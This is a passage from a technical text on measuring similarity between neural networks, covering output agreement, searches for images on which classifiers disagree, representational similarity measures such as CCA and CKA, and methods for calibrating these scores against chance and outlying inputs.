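The evidence for "one way to learn", the more ambitious half of the slogan, is weaker. Differences in accuracy alone would produce part of the contrast between the groups. Two ten-class networks that are each right 83.7 per cent of the time, with independent errors, give the same label to about 70 per cent of test images. At 10 per cent accuracy, they agree on about 10 per cent. The method does not correct for this. The same problem affects the results for partly random labels, because test accuracy falls as more labels are randomised, and agreement should fall too.

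The search probably makes accurate networks seem to agree even more. It moves towards images that the first network labels "ship" with the greatest confidence, and the generator keeps those images close to real photographs. The result is likely to be an obvious ship, which any good classifier would label correctly. Low divergence on such images shows that the networks agree about clear cases, but not how they treat unusual ships or objects that only partly resemble ships.

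Using a generator also doesn't guarantee realistic images. A GAN learns to produce convincing images from random inputs of a typical size, but the search can push z well outside that range. Nguyen and colleagues penalised large inputs in their 2016 search and clipped the values to a plausible range, which improved the images substantially. The objective Gu and Tresp give has no such penalty. Different starting points can also converge on similar images, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, so 100 starts per class may give far fewer than 100 independent tests.

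Even a realistic image may misrepresent a network's ordinary behaviour if it was found by activation maximisation, a search for the input that most strongly activates a given output. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Part of the circuit detects whether the input is a natural image or a synthetic one from such a search. For natural images, the altered "feather" output responds as before. For synthetic images, it copies the response of another unit, such as one for doughnuts, so a search for feathers produces a doughnut. By adding such circuits throughout the last layer, they shuffled the search results for all the classes, while the network's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically on photographs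 and still give quite different results when researchers search for the inputs that activate them most strongly.

Such a circuit would have to be built deliberately, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that in unaltered networks, synthetic images activate largely different units from natural images of the same class. The circuit was designed to defeat a standard search that does not use a GAN. A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifiers should reduce the problem, though it is unclear by how much.

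Networks trained on true labels can look very different when the inputs are made without a generator. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at one layer nearly matched those for a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. Once one layer matches, all later layers match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original image. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50 often looked like noise to people, and other networks generally failed to recognise them. This means that each network treats some images as equivalent that other networks treat as different.

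Feather and colleagues left out any constraint that would make the images look natural, because it could hide how far networks diverge. Gu and Tresp added their generator because unnatural images could make similar networks look different. Both choices are reasonable, but a generator tests whether networks agree on inputs like those in the training data, while an unconstrained search tests the whole predictive function. The low scores therefore support "one way to learn" only for inputs like those in the training data.

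Training also affects how much networks differ outside that range. Metamers from networks trained to resist adversarial changes (small image changes designed to mislead a classifier) were easier for other networks to recognise. The networks in the study varied in architecture and training method, so the metamer results don't show how much a change of seed alone would matter.

### Searching for disagreement instead

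Activation maximisation uses only the first network to find an image, and any disagreement with the second is incidental. A more demanding test searches for disagreement directly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this for classifiers of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10 images. To find an image that network A labels a cat and network B labels a horse, they maximise

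min{ p_A(cat), 1 − p_A(horse), p_B(horse), 1 − p_B(cat) }.

They treated each class as a separate yes-or-no judgement, so a network could give high probabilities to both "cat" and "horse". The score is the minimum of the four terms, so it is high only when each network gives one class a high probability and the other a low one. They counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

Starting from noise, they found such images for pairs of networks drawn from seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. When both networks had ordinary training, people generally could not recognise anything in the images. The result proves that the networks' predictive functions differ, even when the networks agree on nearly all natural images. Again, though, the classifiers differed in design or training, so the experiment did not compare networks that differed only in their random seed.

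In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) search for images on which two classifiers disagree, using a much stronger image generator, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They adjust its inputs to maximise one classifier's probability for a class minus the other's, and can then swap the classifiers and repeat. They point out that this moves the search away from typical members of the class.

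In one test, Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to the text of each class name, with a conventional ImageNet classifier. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", and of spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". The conventional classifier gave these labels little probability. The researchers then found real photographs of similar scenes that led to the same errors, so the differences were not artefacts of the image generator. A comparison that used only the clearest examples of each class could easily have missed these differences.

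A powerful enough search will probably find some disagreement between almost any two networks. A single image on which they disagree proves that the networks compute different functions, but it doesn't show how different those functions are. Judging that requires a baseline, such as how easily the same search finds equally strong disagreement between two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds.

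A stronger version of the experiment by Gu and Tresp would use each network in turn to produce the images. Four networks would then give 12 directed comparisons instead of three, and training each architecture from several seeds would separate the effects of architecture from those of chance. The experiment could also replace Kullback–Leibler divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, correct for accuracy, and report each network's confidence separately. Scoring the generator's images before the search alters them would also help. Gu and Tresp show some of these starting images but report no divergence for them, so it is unclear whether the search reveals anything that random generated images would not reveal. A search for realistic images on which two true-label networks disagree would test the idea of "one way to learn" where it is most likely to fail.

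## Comparing internal representations

Comparing the activations inside two networks can reveal differences that their outputs do not, but activations are harder to compare. The output for "cat" means the same thing in both networks, but hidden units have no fixed order, so a unit in one network may not correspond to the unit at the same position in the other.

### The data

To compare two networks, we run both on the same probe set of n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Row 5 of both matrices describes the same input, but the columns don't correspond, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Most measures begin by centring each column, by subtracting its average over the probe set, and the formulas below assume this.

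The invariances of a similarity measure are the changes to a representation that leave the measure's score the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* arranges the common ones in a hierarchy. Reordering the units is the mildest change. Rotations and reflections include reorderings as a special case and preserve every distance between the inputs' representations. Invertible linear transformations include rotations but can also stretch or shear the points, as long as another linear transformation can undo the change. Two simpler changes are multiplying all activations by the same positive number and shifting every input's representation by the same amount, a shift that centring cancels.

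### Six measures

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly over the probe set. It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. With p correlations ρ₁, …, ρₚ, a common score is their mean:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p.

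Applying an invertible linear transformation to either layer leaves every ρ unchanged. A score of 1 means the narrower layer's activations are an exact linear function of the wider layer's.

Morcos and colleagues noticed that many of these directions kept changing after a network's accuracy had settled, while others stabilised early. They took the unsettled directions to be noise and objected that a plain mean counts them as much as the rest. Their alternative is projection-weighted CCA:

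PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + … + αₚρₚ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th linear combination of X's columns, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weights add up to 1, and directions that account for more of X's activations get more weight. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, but no invertible transformation of Y can.

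An older remedy, singular vector CCA, discards the low-variance directions before computing the correlations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this step removes CCA's invariance to linear transformations, since stretching an axis can change which directions are discarded.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how the two networks relate the inputs to one another. Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and gave an equivalent formula that is often quicker to compute:

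CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Rotating either representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA the same, but stretching one axis does not.

Procrustes distance is what remains between two sets of points after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

distance = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means a perfect match. Multiplying one representation by a constant changes the distance, so researchers often scale both to the same overall size first.

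Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation and then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr(all ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, all ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖), for i < j,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are now the i-th rows of X and Y. RSA is a family of measures, because both the distance and the correlation are open to choice. With Euclidean distance and Spearman's rank correlation, a high score means that the same pairs of inputs are close together and the same pairs far apart, whatever the exact distances.

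Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the closest inputs. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X, and N′(i) is the corresponding set in Y, then

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves each input's neighbours the same. Other changes can also preserve the neighbours while greatly altering the distances between distant inputs.

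### A stretched copy

One network might represent four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network might represent the same inputs with the first coordinate three times as large, as (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Each column of the copy is a multiple of a column of the original, so both canonical correlations are 1, and so is any weighted mean of them. For CKA, YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 2 and 2, and YᵀY has 18 and 2. All other entries are zero, so

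CKA = (6² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(18² + 2²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78.

No rotation brings the copy closer to the original. Two of the points have moved 2 units each, so the Procrustes distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

RSA gives the most surprising result, a Spearman's correlation of exactly 0 between the distances in the original and those in the copy. In the original, the two pairs of opposite points are 2 apart, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In the copy, one opposite pair is 6 apart, the other is still 2 apart, and the remaining pairs are 3.16 apart. One opposite pair is still the farthest apart, but the other is now the closest pair. Pearson's correlation would be 0.32.

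For nearest neighbours, take k = 2. The two stretched points keep both of their neighbours and the other two keep one each, so the score is 0.75. (With only three other points to choose from, unrelated representations would average 0.67.)

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | What close agreement means | Result for the stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | One layer is a linear function of the other | 1 |
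| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling; any invertible linear transformation of Y | The directions that dominate X have linear counterparts in Y | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | The same pairs of inputs have large dot products | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation | The points coincide after a rotation | 2.83 (0 is a perfect match) |
| RSA, Spearman | Rotation, uniform scaling | Distances between inputs have the same order | 0 |
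| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling | Each input has the same closest neighbours | 0.75 |

Rotating the copy changes none of these results. The measures disagree because each is unaffected by a different set of changes, so choosing a measure means choosing which differences between networks to ignore.

A CKA score also isn't a percentage of shared structure. If the second network stretches the first axis tenfold instead of threefold, its points lie almost on a line, yet CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.71. In this example, no amount of stretching can bring it below 0.707.

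A second example shows the opposite weakness, in CCA. Suppose both networks carry the same strong signal, and each also carries a different signal a hundred times fainter. Mean CCA is 0.5, because one direction matches and the other does not, while projection-weighted CCA is 0.99 and CKA is almost 1. If instead the strong signals differ and the faint one is shared, mean CCA is still 0.5, but projection-weighted CCA drops to 0.01 and CKA to almost zero. CKA can also mislead, because two networks with a CKA of almost 1 can still give different outputs if the next layer multiplies the faint signal by a large weight.

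### Which differences should count?

Raghu and colleagues, who brought canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the study of neural networks in 2017, argued that linear transformations should not count as differences, because the next layer can undo them. If a layer's activations change from X to XA, where A is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, their product is still XW and the network's output stays the same.

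Kornblith and colleagues objected that such transformations affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching an axis affects what a network learns next. They also found that networks trained from different seeds have similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the scale of each direction is part of what they share.

If a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, and no input's activations are a linear combination of the others', an invertible linear transformation can turn its activation matrix into that of any other such layer of the same size. A measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations must therefore give all these layers the same score, including one filled with random numbers.

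CKA can distinguish between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the original four points leaves none negative, so they could be the activations of two ReLU units. Tripling the first unit's activation and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the output unchanged, but CKA between the two versions is 0.78. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity which changes while the function stays the same is a property of one particular set of weights. Drawing a broader conclusion from it requires showing that it is stable across seeds. The high-variance directions that Kornblith and colleagues found to be shared between networks are some evidence of such stability, at least for ordinary image classifiers.

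### Learning and memorising, layer by layer

Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) in an early test of whether networks that learn resemble one another more than networks that memorise. They compared the hidden layers of their two groups of five CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on true labels and the other on a shared set of random labels. Each network had 11 convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last, and was trained until its training loss was close to zero. For each layer, they averaged each filter's activations over all image positions, then computed 1 − PWCCA for pairs of true-label networks, pairs of random-label networks, and mixed pairs.

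In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally close. Morcos and colleagues suggest that any image classifier needs similar edge detectors at this stage, whatever its labels. In the later layers, the true-label networks were clearly closer to one another than the random-label networks were, but the distances between true-label networks were still well above zero.

The hidden layers of networks fitted to the same 50,000 random labels were no more similar to one another than to those of a network trained on true labels. This is odd, because each network's output layer has to produce the same labels from the last hidden layer, so some directions in that layer should correlate strongly across networks. Perhaps those directions make up only a small part of the activations, or averaging over positions removed them.

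Morcos and colleagues concluded from the networks' outputs on test images that each network trained on random labels used a different strategy to memorise. Like Gu and Tresp's slogan, this conclusion describes how the networks behave, not which examples they memorised.

Plain CCA gave the same broad pattern but did not show the rise in similarity among true-label networks in their last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare units by their position in the layer, showed no difference between the groups, as expected, because units have no fixed order. All the measures that showed the difference belong to the CCA family. Kornblith and colleagues found projection-weighted CCA much worse than CKA at recognising which layers of two differently seeded networks correspond, so the exact distances are probably less reliable than the contrast between the groups.

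The survey warns that such measures can mislead when applied to outputs. A measure that ignores the order of the columns would give a perfect score to two networks whose outputs were identical except that one swapped the labels for cats and dogs. The measures of agreement and divergence used earlier are safer for outputs.

### The effect of width

Morcos and colleagues also varied the number of filters in every layer, from a quarter of the standard number to seven times as many, with five networks at each width. To keep the comparison fair, they used a random sample of 128 filters at every width. Wider networks were more alike after training, with the average distance between them falling from about 0.47 to 0.28. Between untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training.

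Across these networks, distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity between networks could predict accuracy without any test data. But the networks also differed in width, which probably affected both distance and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't establish that, among networks of the same width, the more similar ones are more accurate.

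Kornblith and colleagues found the same effect of width with CKA, which approached 1 in the widest networks. Early layers reached this level with fewer filters than later layers did. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between unrelated representations also rises with width, so raw CKA scores alone would be weak evidence of the effect. However, it also appears with other measures. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports that activations of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet converge, after a rotation, as the layers get wider.

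Learning rate, like the random seed, can lead otherwise identical networks to learn different representations. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design with different seeds and learning rates, then used CCA to compare their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that matched their learning rates, even though many had similar test accuracy. The same clusters had already appeared in a comparison of how well the networks performed after filters were removed, which did not use CCA.

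### What random labels leave in common

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel et al.) explains why a network's first-layer weights align with the main directions in which the training images vary, even when the labels are random.

The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with more variation in some directions than others, and that the starting weights favour no direction. Reversing one of the main directions of variation, so that positive values become negative, leaves the distributions of the inputs and starting weights unchanged. The labels don't depend on the inputs, so they are unaffected, and training must also produce the same distribution of weights. But the reversal would flip the sign of any correlation between the weights along this direction and those along another, so every such correlation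 must be zero. The covariance matrix of the first-layer weights therefore has the same main directions as that of the inputs.

The result concerns the statistics of many units or many runs, and two networks may have no filter in common, but it is directly linked to CKA. Before the ReLU, the outputs of a layer with p units and weight matrix W for inputs x and x′ have dot product xᵀWᵀWx′. This equals p · xᵀCx′, where C is the average of wwᵀ over the units' weight vectors w. Two layers with the same C therefore have the same dot products up to a constant factor, and their linear CKA is 1 even if no two units match. This may help explain why early layers agree whatever the labels. Such agreement should be interpreted with some caution, because wide layers with untrained random weights also have nearly the same C.

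Real photographs are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found the predicted alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels. When they rescaled the weights to their original size, pre-training on random labels still sped up learning on new images. In a small network, sampling new first-layer filters from the learned covariance reproduced nearly all of this gain. They then built filters for three layers from image statistics alone, without pre-training. After 100 steps on true labels, this network reached 40 per cent test accuracy, compared with 31 per cent from an ordinary initialisation.

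In some settings, training on random labels slowed later learning instead. Many units in the later layers stopped responding to new images, apparently because they had specialised to the old ones. Morcos and colleagues' results are also consistent with general structure in the early layers and specialisation in the later ones.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar division by depth in a transformer trained on ImageNet's true labels. An extra layer was trained to predict an arbitrary label for each training image from the network's features. It could fit about 70 per cent of these labels using features from later in the network, but almost none using the first layer's output. Later layers can therefore agree across networks trained on true labels and still contain enough detail to tell individual images apart.

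Faster learning on a second task is weaker evidence of shared image structure than it first seems. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a network with six convolutional layers to memorise one set of random labels for CIFAR-10 images and then another. After about five epochs, each further epoch on the first set reduced the training needed on the second by roughly one epoch, even when the two sets used different photographs. But training first on images made of random pixels also helped, and for a while each epoch of it reduced the later training by more than one epoch. Random pixels have no edges or textures and vary equally in every direction in pixel space, so the network cannot have learned the structure of photographs from them.

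Yu and Guth then traced where the benefit was stored by resetting parts of the network. The last layer's weights had grown nearly 24-fold during the first task, and the layer's contribution vanished when they restored the weights to their original size. The convolutional layers' contribution survived rescaling but disappeared when they reset the covariance of the weights. Keeping only the covariance preserved some of that contribution, so covariance is only part of the explanation, at least in the one architecture they tested.

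Partly random labels have a milder effect. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, used a neighbour-based measure called information imbalance:

Δ(X → Y) = (2/n) × the average rank in Y of each input's nearest neighbour in X.

Ranks start at 0, so the measure is 0 if every nearest neighbour in X is also nearest in Y, and about 1 if the two representations are unrelated. Unlike CKA, its value can depend on the direction of comparison. If Δ(X → Y) is smaller than Δ(Y → X), X predicts neighbours in Y better than Y predicts those in X, and Umar and colleagues call X the more informative representation.

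In one experiment, ten networks were trained from different seeds at each of many widths and compared on 2,000 test images. In very wide networks, the imbalance between hidden layers fell to almost zero even when some of the training labels were wrong. The imbalance between the class scores, just before their conversion into probabilities, fell to almost zero only with clean labels. The wrong labels had mainly affected the last step, from the hidden layer to the output.

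This agrees with *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), which describes earlier work by Ketha and Ramaswamy on networks that memorise wrong labels. Even as such a network becomes less accurate on new inputs, its hidden layers still contain patterns that apply to those inputs, and a simple classifier applied to those layers can classify them more accurately than the network itself.

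However, Umar and colleagues found that when the labels were entirely random, hidden representations were less informative than features made from random weights. This need not conflict with the benefit that Maennel and colleagues found. Weights that help a network learn a new task quickly may still represent new images poorly before that learning begins, particularly in a layer that has specialised to the old images.

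### Practical choices

Two networks can look alike in one layer and different in another. Comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other shows more than reporting only the best match, which tends to improve by chance as the number of layer pairs grows. The best match can also be nearly arbitrary when many layers within a network are alike. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last layer's.

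In transformers, similarity scores also depend on where within a layer the representations are taken from. Attention, the operation that moves information between parts of a text, depends on dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, applying any invertible linear transformation to the queries and a compensating one to the keys leaves these dot products unchanged. The model behaves exactly as before, but distances and angles among the queries can change almost arbitrarily. CKA or nearest neighbours computed on queries may therefore reflect arbitrary properties of the weights. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, is unaffected by this particular change and is a safer place to apply these measures.

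Convolutional layers and language models produce many activation vectors for each input. A convolutional layer with 512 filters and a 4 × 4 grid of positions has 8,192 activations per image. Averaging over positions, as Morcos and colleagues did, leaves 512 columns but discards where in the image each feature appeared. Keeping separate columns for each position preserves that information but requires many more inputs. Treating each position as a separate row gives 16 times as many rows, but they are not independent because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image.

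Researchers comparing language models can average the activations over all the tokens in a text (the pieces into which a model splits it) or use only the last token's. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text, but they may mostly reflect the model's prediction of what comes next. If two models split text differently, their tokens don't match one to one, so a comparison needs a single vector per text or some other way to align their activations.

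The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. CCA requires many more inputs than units. With 1,000 images and 8,192 units, it will normally give a perfect score to any two layers, trained or not. CKA still distinguishes between layers at that size, but its standard estimate is too high, and the survey recommends a corrected estimator when there are fewer inputs than units. For nearest-neighbour measures, adding inputs while keeping k fixed makes the test stricter, because an input's ten closest neighbours among 10,000 are usually much closer than its ten closest among 1,000. Scores are comparable only when the number of inputs and k are the same.

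It also matters whether the inputs come from the training set. Morcos and colleagues compared hidden layers on the training images, which suits a study of how networks store what they have fitted. Using unseen images would test whether networks represent new inputs alike. For networks that memorise, the two comparisons may give different results, as they did for the outputs.

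## Checking a similarity score against chance and known cases

A CKA score of 0.5 may reflect substantial agreement between two layers, or it may be what two tables of random numbers would give. Researchers need a null baseline to distinguish these cases, which is the score the measure gives to unrelated representations. A self-agreement ceiling, the score between two runs of the same training procedure, shows how high a score could reasonably be.

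### What unrelated representations score

Suppose X and Y are matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n rows for inputs and d columns for units. CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is an input's dot product with itself, a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each of the other entries is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers. These entries average 0, and their squares average d. The same holds for YYᵀ. In the dot product of the two matrices, the n diagonal positions contribute about d² each and the rest cancel out, which leaves nd². The squared length of either matrix is about nd² + n²d. Therefore

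CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

If two representations are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in one are effectively chosen at random from the other n − 1 inputs, regardless of its neighbours in the second. Each has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the second, so the expected mutual nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the representations.

| Score for unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs | 100 units | 1,000 units | 8,192 units |
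|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RSA | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

If the two layers differ in width, the chance level of CKA is the geometric mean of the chance levels for each width, so a layer of 100 units and one of 1,000 would score about 0.21 by chance. This follows from a more general formula in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), which takes it from earlier statistical work.

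Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same calculation gives D/(n + D), where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² and the λs are the variances along the main directions. D equals d if all directions vary equally and 1 if only one varies. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that D is usually far smaller than the number of units, so d/(n + d) tends to overstate the chance level for a real layer.

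Width also inflates the scores of representations that are related. Suppose corresponding units in two layers have a correlation of 0.5 and are otherwise independent. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, it is about 0.63. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

### Debiased CKA

The chance score of CKA comes entirely from the diagonal, which compares each input with itself. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero. Call the results K and L, with row sums kᵢ and lᵢ, and define

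H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms do the centring. The score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It averages about 0 for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared layers of two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the recordings. For brain scans (fMRI), the true recordings scored only slightly higher than the same recordings in shuffled order, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, small for the true fMRI recordings, and zero for the true MEG recordings.

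### Choosing the best-matching layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 144 would be on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper networks still tend to get a higher top score by chance.

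Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic networks whose layers held only random numbers. The best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with two. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem, because the correction did not account for picking the highest score.

### Calibration by shuffling

Their solution handles width and depth together and works with any similarity measure:

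1. Compute the statistic to be reported, with the inputs correctly paired. If that is the highest score over all pairs of layers, compute the highest score.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second network's representations, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and recompute the whole statistic. This leaves each network's activations intact and destroys only the match between them.
3. Repeat with at least 200 different shuffles.
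4. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order, and set a threshold τ that a chance result would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
5. Rescale, so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Suppose two pairs of layers each have a CKA of 0.62. For the narrower pair, τ is 0.10, so the calibrated score is 0.52/0.90, or about 0.58. For the wider pair, τ is 0.51, so the calibrated score is 0.11/0.49, or about 0.22.

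The rescaling matters as much as the threshold. In the example of units with a correlation of 0.5, the chance level is 0.5 and the raw score is 0.625. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.125, while rescaling gives 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, the score with unlimited inputs. (The actual procedure gives slightly less, because τ lies a little above the average chance score.)

The calibrated score depends on the 5 per cent level, so Gröger and colleagues also report a p-value. They calculate it by adding one to the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one, then dividing by one plus the number of shuffles. For CKA, their method closely matches the debiased version. When they applied it to earlier comparisons of image and language models, the apparent convergence of more capable models largely disappeared under CKA but not under mutual nearest neighbours.

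### What shuffling leaves in

A calibrated score above zero shows that two representations of the same inputs are related, but not why. For example, both networks might place two photographs of snow close together only because both photographs are white.

Untrained networks give a sense of how large this effect can be. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of an image classifier: one trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, one trained with random labels, and one untrained. In the early layers, the version trained on true labels had a fairly high CKA with both of the others, although its filters looked nothing like theirs. The scores were not calibrated, so layer width may account for part of them. But wide layers with random weights also preserve much of the geometry of their inputs, and shuffling does not remove this similarity. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced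 CKA to zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which has far less structure to preserve than photographs.

Different baselines therefore rule out different explanations:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Layer width, number of inputs, search over layers |
| Untrained networks with the same architectures | Architecture and inputs, without any learning |
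| Simple input features, such as average colour or text length | Obvious properties of the inputs |
| Inputs shuffled only within each class | Both networks separate the same classes |

Another option is to use regression to remove the part of each network's similarities that the inputs' own similarities can predict. Gröger and colleagues cite this method from Cui and colleagues.

Shuffling is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a probe set contains ten frames from each of 100 videos, frames from the same video will be alike. Shuffling individual frames destroys that structure and may make the threshold too low. Shuffling whole videos as units avoids this.

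### The self-agreement ceiling

Suppose networks with architectures A and B have an average debiased CKA of 0.60. If two runs of A from different seeds score 0.65 and two runs of B score 0.70, changing the architecture makes little more difference than changing the seed. If the two runs score 0.95 for each architecture, 0.60 is evidence that architecture has a large effect. These same-architecture comparisons must use the same layers, probe set and measure as the main comparison. An exact copy of a network always scores 1 against the original, so it can't serve as the ceiling when the question is about a training procedure.

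Estimating the ceiling takes several networks, and the estimate's precision is easy to overstate. Ten networks form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network can lower nine scores at once.

In an extreme case, each pair's score is an average plus one contribution from each of the two networks, with no other variation. If the contributions have variance v, a single score has variance 2v. The mean of 45 independent scores would have variance 2v/45, but the mean over the 45 pairs formed by ten networks has variance 4v/10, nine times as much. The true standard error is therefore three times the one calculated by treating the pairs as independent, and the 45 pairs estimate the average only as precisely as five independent pairs would. A simple check is to leave out one network at a time, along with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes.

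The same dependence affects any method that learns from pairs of networks. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train a model to predict representational similarity from networks' architectures and weights alone. They divide the networks into training and test groups before forming any pairs, so no network appears in both groups.

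### Outlying inputs

Linear CKA can depend almost entirely on a few inputs with very large activations. Take 10,000 inputs and 100 independent units, make an exact copy of the representation, and move one input in the copy extremely far from the rest. That input's dot product with itself now outweighs every other entry of YYᵀ, so CKA reduces to the size of the corresponding entry of XXᵀ relative to the whole matrix:

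CKA ≈ 100 / √(10,000 × 100² + 10,000² × 100) ≈ 0.001.

The score is almost zero, although 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs have not moved.

Davari and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on a trained network's representation of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. CKA fell sharply when they moved a single image's representation far enough. It also fell sharply when they moved a whole class in a direction that kept the classes separable, even though the same linear classifier could still label both the original and altered representations with over 90 per cent accuracy.

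Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make the first and last layers look very similar, or arrange the grid of scores into a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points from the original 85.9 per cent. Networks are not ordinarily trained to change their CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues do not conclude that CKA is useless. But they point to earlier work in which a few dominant inputs made long runs of layers in large networks seem similar.

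Outliers can raise CKA as well. If the same input has enormous activations in both networks, its entry dominates both matrices and CKA is close to 1. Shuffling usually breaks this match, so the chance scores are low and the score stays high after calibration. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations would reveal the problem.

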